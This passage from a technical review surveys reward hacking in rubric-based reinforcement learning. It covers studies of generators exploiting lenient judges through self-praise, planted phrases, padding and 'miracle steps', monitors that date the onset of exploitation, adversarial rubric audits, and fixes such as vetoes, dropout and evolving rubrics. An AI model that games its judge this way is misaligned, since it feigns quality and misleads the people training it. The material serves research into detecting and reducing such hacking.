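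The researchers tried four features: chosen words (such as "empower" in one run), a warm or reassuring tone, self-praise, and a fixed three-part format. They planted each in an instruction-following task and a medical one. The onset of exploitation is the step at which the average bonus has passed a threshold and the feature appears in a certain share of the high-scoring answers. Because any single threshold would be arbitrary, they tried twelve combinations and took the step that came up most often.

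Generators exploited every combination except tone in instruction following and format in medicine, perhaps because those features were too rare for the generator to produce by chance. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that the feature was more common among successful answers early in training, and a ratio below 1 means that it was less common.

| Planted feature | Task | Onset (step) | Early odds ratio | Onset estimated by the detection agent |
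|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Medical | 68 | 1.02 | 75 |
| Words | Medical | 91 | 0.91 | 86 |
| Words | Instructions | 116 | 1.09 | 132 |
| Format | Instructions | 301 | 0.86 | 383 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 460 | 0.57 | 454 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 0.53 | 482 |

Self-praise, which went with worse answers, took by far the longest to spread. Wang and colleagues say features that accompany good work spread sooner, whatever the size of the bonus, but some of their results don't fit this. When they repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, the words in the medical task had a lower odds ratio than the format in instruction following, but spread much sooner both times. There were also only six runs, so the evidence for the pattern comes mostly from self-praise.

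After the onset, how quickly a feature spread depended on how easily the generator could produce it. Most features became much more common within 100 steps, but the format spread slowly. When the researchers asked the generator directly for each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

The last column of the table comes from an agent that searches the training logs for when exploitation began. It sees the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus or what the planted feature is. It compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about what has changed, counts how often the suspected feature appears, and narrows down the step where the count began to rise sharply. The best version found exploitation in all six runs and was off by 20 steps on average, for about five US cents per run. Most of the total error came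 from the format run, where the feature spread so gradually that the plausible onset ranges from step 301 to step 443.

General coding agents given the same logs also found all six cases, with average errors of 33 to 70 steps. A simpler monitor that judged sampled answers without comparing them across stages missed three, and giving it the scores didn't help. A human reader would have the same difficulty, because a single answer that ends with "feel free to ask" looks normal and only the change over time is suspicious.

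The agent may do worse in practice. All six logs it examined contained exploitation, and Wang and colleagues didn't test it on the two runs without any, so its false alarm rate is unknown. It also worked after training had finished, with the late answers available for comparison, which is easier than detecting exploitation during a run. It was better at estimating when exploitation began than at explaining it. In the medical tone run, its estimate was within 7 steps of the onset, but it blamed padding with commentary about the answer. A repeated phrase is also easier to find than a subtle loss of coherence, which leaves no particular word to count.

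### Auditing the rubric

A developer can also test a rubric before training a model on it. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) treat a judge and its rubric as one measuring instrument. They check whether each criterion is well formed (for example, whether it measures only one thing), whether different judges give similar scores with it, whether it helps a judge predict which answers people prefer, and whether an answer can score high while violating what the criterion is meant to require.

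The last three correspond to agreement, validity and robustness, which people often confuse. Judges agree when they reach the same verdicts, which can happen because they all misread a criterion in the same way. A measure is valid if it tracks what it should, which here is human preference. It is robust if it still tracks human preference when somebody is trying to raise the score. A rubric can predict preferences well on ordinary answers without being robust.

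To test robustness, one model writes responses designed to score highly on a criterion while violating its intent. The judge scores them, and a separate checking model, which doesn't see the scores, decides whether each high-scoring response is a cheat. The verified fool rate is the share of attempts that score at least 7 out of 10 and that the checking model confirms as cheats. At 500 attempts per criterion, a rubric of 20 criteria needs 10,000 attempts.

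Roy and colleagues audited rubrics from six automatic methods, including their own. Each rubric applies to many questions, unlike the question-specific ones that Mahmoud and colleagues used. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Method | Agreement between judges | Human preferences predicted | Verified fool rate |
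|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 68.2% | 33.0% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.56 | 67.5% | 51.7% |
| PReMISE | 0.53 | 65.0% | 46.4% |
| AutoRule | 0.51 | 68.2% | 50.2% |
| CritiQ | 0.36 | 68.1% | 43.9% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 68.7% | 29.7% |

Judges agreed least when using the Auto-Rubric criteria, which were the hardest to cheat. They agreed almost as well using Inverse CAI as using any other rubric, but attackers succeeded against it more than half the time. The methods hardly differ in accuracy on preferences. Auto-Rubric isn't simply the best choice, though, because only about 3% of its criteria applied to a typical question on the one dataset where the researchers measured this.

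Rewriting the PReMISE criteria to close loopholes lowered their fool rate from 46.4% to 36.0%. Agreement went from 0.53 to 0.52 and accuracy from 65.0% to 64.9%, so a developer who tracked only those two figures would have seen no improvement.

The fool rates are rough estimates. When three people reviewed a sample of the responses that the checking model had called cheats, the majority confirmed 72.7% of them. If the same share held for all the responses it called cheats, the 46.4% fool rate would fall to about 34%. However, the checker may also have missed some cheats, and a cleverer attacker might succeed more often. The attacker also reads the rubric and tries to break it, whereas a generator only receives scores and drifts towards whatever raises them. Roy and colleagues leave the use of these rubrics as training rewards to future work, so nobody yet knows how well a low fool rate predicts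 successful training.

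## What reduces the problem

Researchers have tried to fix the judge, the rubric and the training procedure, but most fixes change only one of the three.

### Stronger judges and smaller criteria

The simplest remedy is a stronger judge, which greatly reduced false credit in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, but price is the main obstacle. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Yang and colleagues used to check their Rubric Dropout runs, costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini per input token and 25 times as much per output token. Their training needed verdicts on 16 answers per question, so they used GPT-4o-mini for the rewards and Sonnet only for a check every 20 steps.

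Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, compared several candidate judges with human marks on answers to 1,000 prompts and chose GPT-4.1-mini as a compromise between accuracy and cost. Every candidate did worse on expert questions (0.768 on average) than on general ones (0.811), on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Moving to a newer cheap judge helps only partly. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it, leaving the general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still gave the credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted the general remarks and kept the required content, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. So the newer judge reacted more to the missing content, but it usually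 gave the credit anyway. Some of the original credits were probably false, which would have left GPT-5.5 little to delete.

Splitting compound criteria addresses the most common type of false credit in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, in which the judge skipped one of the conditions. For example, "Says that ibuprofen irritates the stomach and weakens platelets" becomes two criteria, so a text that mentions only the stomach gets half the credit instead of all of it. The two new criteria have to share the original weight, or the split will make the rubric favour contents over coherence even more.

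Splitting a criterion can also remove a connection that the original required. For example, "recommends paracetamol because ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding" might be split into "recommends paracetamol" and "mentions that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding". A text can then meet both criteria without giving the bleeding risk as the reason for the recommendation.

Tests of finer criteria show modest gains. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a rubric gave the better of two answers the higher score on nine test sets. Rubrics that a language model wrote directly from the question did so 70.1% of the time on average. Two methods that write detailed checklists reached 71.0% and 73.0%, and one that breaks coarse criteria into finer ones reached 72.1%. Each of the three did worse than the direct rubrics on some test sets. These methods also change more than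 how fine the criteria are, so the effect of splitting alone could be larger or smaller. The effect may also depend on the judge, since Shan and Shao cite work suggesting that small judges need more precise criteria than large ones.

Another option is to give the language model less to decide. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), ordinary programs check every criterion they can, and the judge gets only the context it needs for each remaining one. Programs can reliably count words or compare a number with the correct one. This approach helps least with the criteria closest to coherence, because a program can't tell whether a reason supports a piece of advice.

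### What a quotation can prove

A developer can require the judge to quote the passage that meets each criterion, and have a program confirm that the passage appears in the answer. This should stop the judge from crediting something the answer never mentions. In an example from Fan and Yoon, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent operation. The criterion requires the chatbot to ask where the patient lives. The chatbot only remarks that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met. A judge that had to quote the question would have found no question to quote, though it might have quoted the remark about regions instead.

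Fan and Yoon didn't require quotations, but they tested a related check. Their judge gives each criterion three scores between 0 and 1: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the answer or other permitted evidence supports it. The criterion then gets the lowest of the three:

credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

If the judge gives the stent answer 0.9 for satisfaction but 0.1 for coverage, the credit is 0.1. Without these checks, a 4-billion-parameter generator scored 1.22 points lower on the accuracy part of HealthBench's hardest questions, where the full method reached 13.02. A related model that reads images scored 2.59 points lower on dental X-rays. The comparison also removed a cap on the reward for answers with unsupported claims, so the coverage score accounts for only part of the difference. The same judge gives all three scores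 and can get them all wrong.

A quotation proves only that some words are present. The listing answer about warfarin contains "platelets" and "the stomach lining", so a lenient judge could quote both. A stricter rule could require the quoted passage itself to make the required claim. That would exclude these quotations, but the judge would still have to decide whether a passage makes the claim, which is the judgment it got wrong before.

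Even a perfect quotation for every criterion wouldn't show that the answer is coherent, because coherence depends on how passages relate to one another. A judge could quote the same passages from the explaining answer if its sentences were shuffled. It could also quote "ibuprofen makes platelets less able to stick together" from an answer that goes on to recommend ibuprofen. A judge could quote two sentences and explain how they connect, but nobody can check that explanation by searching the text.

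A judge can support a verdict that a text contains a false statement by quoting the statement. If it has to do this before deducting points, it will find it harder to penalise an answer for an error the answer doesn't contain. Quotations can't help prove that a text has no false statements, since there is nothing to quote.

### Penalties, vetoes and quality scores

A penalty works only if it exceeds what a bad answer gains from extra content. In the earlier example, it had to outweigh three ordinary criteria. Automatically written rubrics rarely include penalties that large. The instructions that Gunjal and colleagues gave their rubric writer define an essential criterion as one whose "omission invalidates the response". But missing one lowers the weighted sum by 1.0, and an answer can make up for that by meeting two important criteria, weighted 0.7 each. The same instructions make conciseness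 optional, with a weight of 0.3, so burying an essential fact under padding lowers the score by less than a third as much as leaving it out.

A minimum standard avoids this by making certain faults cancel the whole reward. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the ordinary score by the verdict on each anti-hacking criterion, which is 1 if the answer respects it and 0 if not:

reward = ordinary score × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

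In the example with nine presence criteria and one against false statements, each of weight 1, the coherent answer scored 0.70 and the list 0.90. If the false-statement criterion becomes a veto, the coherent answer still scores 0.70, but the list scores 0 however many other criteria it meets.

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues used vetoes of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025). They studied how their generator exploited an early version of the reward and wrote criteria against the tricks they found. One trick was self-praise, which Rezaei and colleagues illustrate with the phrase "The following advice is the most relevant". If an answer contains that phrase, a veto removes all the credit it earned on other criteria.

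It isn't clear how much the vetoes contributed to the finished model. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared that model, Rubicon-Preview, with the one it started from and found higher scores on several tests of open-ended writing, especially Arena-Hard, but lower scores on two tests of following instructions. Arena-Hard is a poor test of the vetoes, because scores on it held up when Wang and colleagues' generator learned to praise itself. The comparison also covers the whole training process, so the vetoes may not be responsible for either the gains or the losses.

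*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a more cautious version for image generators. If a check detects a known exploit, it cancels any positive reward the image got for overall appeal but leaves a negative reward unchanged. Avoiding the exploit earns no reward. Rewarding a generator for avoiding faults gives it something new to exploit, as with the empty answer that scored well because it contained no false statements.

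When a judge wrongly applies a veto, a good answer loses its whole score. If a rubric has five vetoes and the judge wrongly applies each to 5% of good answers, about 23% of good answers score 0 (1 − 0.95⁵, if the mistakes are independent). A veto also gives an answer with one trivial error the same score as an answer with ten dangerous ones. And if every answer in a group scores 0, GRPO has no differences to learn from. Vetoes therefore suit faults that are serious and easy to recognise, such as self-praise. Incoherence suits a veto less well, because judges often fail to notice that steps are in the wrong order, and a disorganised answer may still help the reader.

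Fan and Yoon use a softer rule that includes coherence by name. The judge rates the whole answer from 0 to 1 for relevance, coherence and concision, and the lowest rating, Q, scales the rubric score:

reward = rubric score × (1 + Q) / 2

A list that meets every criterion but has a Q of 0.2 scores 0.60. A well-organised answer that meets two thirds of the criteria and has a Q of 0.9 narrowly beats it with 0.63. But an answer with a Q of 0 still keeps half its rubric score, so a complete and accurate list can beat any coherent answer that meets fewer than half the criteria. Because Fan and Yoon kept this factor in every version they trained, their results don't show whether it helped.

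### Attacking a rubric before training

Penalties and vetoes cover only the faults that somebody thought of. RubricArmor, the method in *Rubric Armor*, looks for faults the rubric misses by attacking the rubric. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the capital, so the answer gets full marks.

The method starts with a rubric that a language model has written from the question. An attacking model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and describes the fault. If the judge gives that answer full marks, another model, which doesn't see the rubric, decides whether the fault is real and serious. If it is, a different model rewrites the criteria. The new rubric replaces the old one only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model agrees that the other valid criteria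 are intact. This continues for up to seven rounds, but stops early after three in a row without an accepted change.

The researchers tested which parts of the attack matter by removing them, using the same nine test sets as before.

| How the rubric was made | Better answer got the higher score |
|---|---|
| Written directly from the question | 70.1% |
| Revised after a model described possible faults, with no example answer | 71.7% |
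| Revised after example answers without deliberate faults | 72.8% |
| ChasingTail, the best competing method | 74.0% |
| RubricArmor | 77.1% |

Asking a model to criticise its own rubric helped little. The attack seems to work only with an actual answer that is deliberately bad but still passes the rubric. Repairing the rubrics barely lengthened them. On one group of test sets, the average rose from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria, so most of the gain came from better criteria rather than additional ones.

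*Rubric Armor* used rubrics for 2,000 real user questions to train three small generators, a step that Roy and colleagues' audit didn't take with its repaired rubrics. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. With Qwen2.5-7B, the win rate against a reference model on AlpacaEval, a test of general questions, rose from 27.7% to 39.6%, but only from 28.9% to 33.6% after a correction for answer length. More than half of the apparent gain was therefore tied to longer answers, though the corrected figure was still above the 30.2% for directly written rubrics.

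The same generator also improved from 28.9 to 32.2 on HealthBench's hardest questions, which were not used in training. Its score for communication quality on those questions rose by 3.6 points, while ChasingTail's rubrics lowered it by 1.5. This is encouraging because lists of facts tend to communicate poorly. But nobody tracked false credit during these runs, so the evidence that RubricArmor reduces reward hacking is indirect.

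RubricArmor needs several rounds of model calls for each question, but only once, before training, and more than half of the questions stopped early. Its main weakness is that the same model serves as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer. If that model doesn't classify an incoherent answer as a serious failure, it won't confirm the attack, and the rubric will keep the gap. The gains also varied with the model. On JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers, RubricArmor raised the accuracy of rubrics written by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 62.1% to 73.6%, but raised the accuracy of those written by the stronger GLM-5.1 only from 85.4% to 86.3%.

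### Hiding criteria during training

Rubric Dropout leaves the judge and the rubric alone and changes which criteria count. At each training step, a program randomly removes a fraction f of the criteria for a question, keeping at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest:

reward = Σ mₖwₖsₖ / Σ mₖwₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, sₖ is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 if not, and mₖ is 1 if the criterion counts in this step and 0 if not. All answers to the same question are scored on the same subset of criteria so that their scores are comparable. The judge still marks the full rubric, so the method needs no extra calls.

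Yang and colleagues explain the idea in terms of the variation that dropout adds. Suppose one answer leads the group by 4 points because of a single criterion, and another leads by 4 points because of four criteria worth 1 point each. When half of the criteria are removed at random, both answers still lead by 2 points on average. But the first answer's lead is either 4 or 0, while the second's is between 1 and 3 about 88% of the time. The generator therefore gets a noisier signal about the trick that depends on one criterion, and should learn it more slowly. They treat this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

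They call GPT-4o-mini's score the proxy score and Claude Sonnet 4.6's the "gold" score, their best estimate of quality. The overclaim fraction is the share of all criteria that the proxy judge accepts and the gold judge rejects. The table gives averages over steps 400 to 600 for the 8-billion-parameter generator, on questions outside its training set.

| Criteria removed | Gold score, medical | Overclaim, medical | Gold score, science | Overclaim, science |
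|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline. In the medical runs, the gold score peaked at nearly the same level with and without it. In science, the gold score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria removed, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. At step 600, about 39% of the credit GPT-4o-mini gave in science was still false, down from 48%. On the medical questions, removing 60% of the criteria was worse than removing none, probably because the remaining ones no longer covered what makes a good answer.

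The medical gains are uncertain. The largest was 3.0 points, from a 4-billion-parameter generator whose gold score was 23.2% without dropout and 26.2% with it. Yang and colleagues repeated the dropout run in this setting, but in no other medical or science setting, and the second run scored 23.1%, which is no gain. The science gains are more convincing because they are larger and appeared at all three generator sizes.

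Many rubrics include the same requirement more than once. In one medical rubric from the study, several criteria require the ages at which a childhood elbow injury is most common, so if dropout removes one, another can still reward the same phrase. When f is 50%, independent dropout removes both of two duplicate criteria only 25% of the time. Block dropout raises this to 50% by grouping similar criteria and removing them together. It added 0.8 points to the 8-billion-parameter generator's gold score in medicine and 1.5 in science.

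Dropout offers little protection against an answer like the warfarin list. With a generous judge, the list meets all five criteria, so it gets full marks on any subset of them. Dropout works against a trick that exploits one or a few criteria, but a generator that mentions everything mostly keeps its advantage because that advantage is spread across the criteria. The rewards also still come from the weak judge, whose mistakes remain in every criterion that isn't dropped.

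### Rubrics that change with the generator

If a generator develops new faults during training, the rubric can change in response. At each step, Rezaei and colleagues use o3-mini to compare eight pairs of answers to the same question, with one answer in each pair from the current generator and the other from an earlier version. The model turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new weighted criteria and merges duplicates. This adds about eight criteria to the human-written rubric for that step. Some target habits that presence criteria encourage, such as one that rewards an answer for avoiding "over-specification and over-enumeration".

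The table compares several ways of training Qwen2.5-7B on general questions. The figures are wins against a reference model on AlpacaEval, before and after correcting for length.

| Training signal | Wins | Wins, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| One overall score, no rubric | 42.2% | 26.9% |
| Fixed human-written rubric | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| The same, plus a fixed list of general requirements | 44.4% | 30.3% |
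| Changing rubric, compared with the original generator | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| Changing rubric, compared with the previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% |

The fixed human rubric raised the win rate by 16 points, but after the length correction the generator was no better than before training. The changing rubrics kept a gain of 2 to 3 points after the correction, and the fixed list of general requirements did about as well as the weaker of them. On Arena-Hard, the changing rubrics had a clearer advantage, scoring 55.7% and 56.5% against 53.8% for the fixed list.

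Rezaei and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for adding criteria. They show that the error in a training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric. The proof assumes that the judge marks correctly and that the criteria already in the rubric belong there. A badly chosen new criterion can therefore make the update worse, and choosing well depends on o3-mini identifying what is wrong with an answer. The method also needs eight comparisons and a merging step each time a question comes up, whereas RubricArmor does its work in advance.

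MetaRubric, Fan and Yoon's method, changes existing criteria instead of adding new ones. After each stage of training, it gives more weight to the groups of criteria that the generator fails most often, within limits that stop a minor criterion from outranking a vital one. A language model then proposes clearer wording, such as "asks for the patient's location" in place of "considers the patient's location". MetaRubric keeps the new wording only if it makes the judge agree more closely with a reference panel on separate answers and a review confirms that the requirement is still the same. The method is therefore better suited to clarifying vague criteria than to supplying missing ones.

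MetaRubric beat ordinary GRPO with a fixed judge in all 21 comparisons, but its lead over other training algorithms was much smaller. On PubMedQA, a test of medical research questions, the 8-billion-parameter generator scored 76.8% with MetaRubric and 70.0% with GRPO, while three alternatives to GRPO scored between 76.2% and 76.6%. On HealthBench's hardest questions, the smaller generator's accuracy score was 13.0 with MetaRubric and 13.3 with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by answer length or standard deviation. Some of the damage attributed to rubrics may therefore come from the training formula.

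Fan and Yoon also retrained the smaller generator from the start with the final, improved rubric. It scored 9.0, below the 10.6 from GRPO with a fixed judge. They suggest that changes to the rubric have to follow the generator's errors as they appear. That would be a reason to update the rubric during training, but each result comes from one run, so the gap could partly be chance.

The two kinds of weight change tested so far had opposite results. Yang and colleagues shifted weight to the criteria on which the answers in a group differ most, and the gold score on medical questions was 27.0%, lower than with no remedy. They suspect that this method puts the most pressure on the criteria the generator is learning to game. MetaRubric may avoid this problem because it limits its weight changes and measures failures with a separate round of grading, but nobody has compared the two methods directly.

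Changing rubrics can also drift. Shan and Shao warn of feedback loops when the generator's answers shape the criteria that then reward them. They propose keeping a fixed set of answers and scoring it again throughout training:

drift = 1 − correlation between a criterion's current scores and its original scores

Drift is 0 if the ranking of the fixed answers stays the same. A high value is a reason to inspect the criterion, though a revision may also have corrected a bad one. The measure is still untested.

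### Rewarding the reasoning in maths

A correct final answer is also a named element, because a program can find it at one spot in a solution without reading the rest. In maths, it often supplies the whole reward. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a generator trained this way and found many correct answers with unsound reasoning. One example simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes, which happens to give the correct 1/4. In a "miracle step", the solution goes wrong or stops making sense, and the correct result then appears with no derivation.

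The generator could often produce these answers without any reasoning. For 83% of the problems with miracle steps, the right answer was among its 64 most likely guesses when it had to answer immediately, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of unsound solution. Mang and colleagues think it had probably memorised many of the answers, although they can't rule out other explanations.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each problem, with criteria such as checking that a division is valid and justifying each link between steps. A small judge, trained for the task, read each solution with its rubric and scored it from 0 to 10. Two copies of the same 4-billion-parameter generator trained on about 9,000 problems. One was rewarded based on its final answer and the other based on the judge's score.

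The main test was AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, with 1,024 attempts at each. A problem counted as solved if at least one attempt had both the right answer and sound reasoning. The generator rewarded for answers solved 26.7% of the problems, and the one trained with rubrics solved 62.6%. Across four sets of problems, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer solutions having more room for mistakes. Longer solutions were somewhat less likely to be sound, so length doesn't seem to have fooled the checker.

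Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores that trained the judge, and checked the reasoning in the test, so a generator trained on its standards might get higher scores from Gemini than it should. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini's verdicts with those of human experts and found no bias towards their method, so bias probably doesn't explain a gain of this size. But they didn't test Gemini as a judge without rubrics, so some of the gain may come from Gemini's ability rather than the rubrics. Of the solutions with correct answers that the training judge scored 10 out of 10, 17.6% still had unsound reasoning.

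This remedy suits maths unusually well because each step either follows or doesn't, and a rubric can cover the links between steps as easily as the steps themselves. The judge also gave one score after reading the whole solution with the rubric, instead of adding up separate marks, much like the format that worked best for Gunjal and colleagues. The same approach could apply to the warfarin question, with a criterion such as "derives the advice from the bleeding risk". Such criteria would be harder to write for a story or a long report, where a good text can connect its parts in many ways.

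### Going back to an overall score

A judge that rates the whole text without a rubric can penalize faults that nobody listed, as Mahmoud and colleagues' holistic judges did with padding. However, when Rezaei and colleagues used o3-mini's overall scores as a reward, the generator's length-corrected win rate fell slightly, and a fixed human-written rubric gave better results on every benchmark they used.

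The poor result after the length correction fits many judges' preferences for length and formatting. A rubric at least limits how many points those preferences can add, whereas they can raise an overall score without anyone noticing. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey of both approaches, says that reward models that give an overall score often treat alignment as a "black box". A developer who sees a score rise from 7 to 8 can't tell whether the answer is clearer or has more headings. The judge's explanation may help, but judges sometimes describe an error correctly and leave the score unchanged.

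Combining rubric scores with an overall judgement avoids some of these problems. Fan and Yoon's quality factor lets an overall judgement reduce a rubric score but never raise it, so attractive formatting can't make up for missing content. The text-to-image system does the reverse by including overall preference in the reward and letting specific checks cancel it. Both methods still depend on the holistic judge noticing incoherence. A developer could test this before training by giving the judge pairs of answers with the same content, one in a sensible order and one scrambled, and checking that the scores differ.
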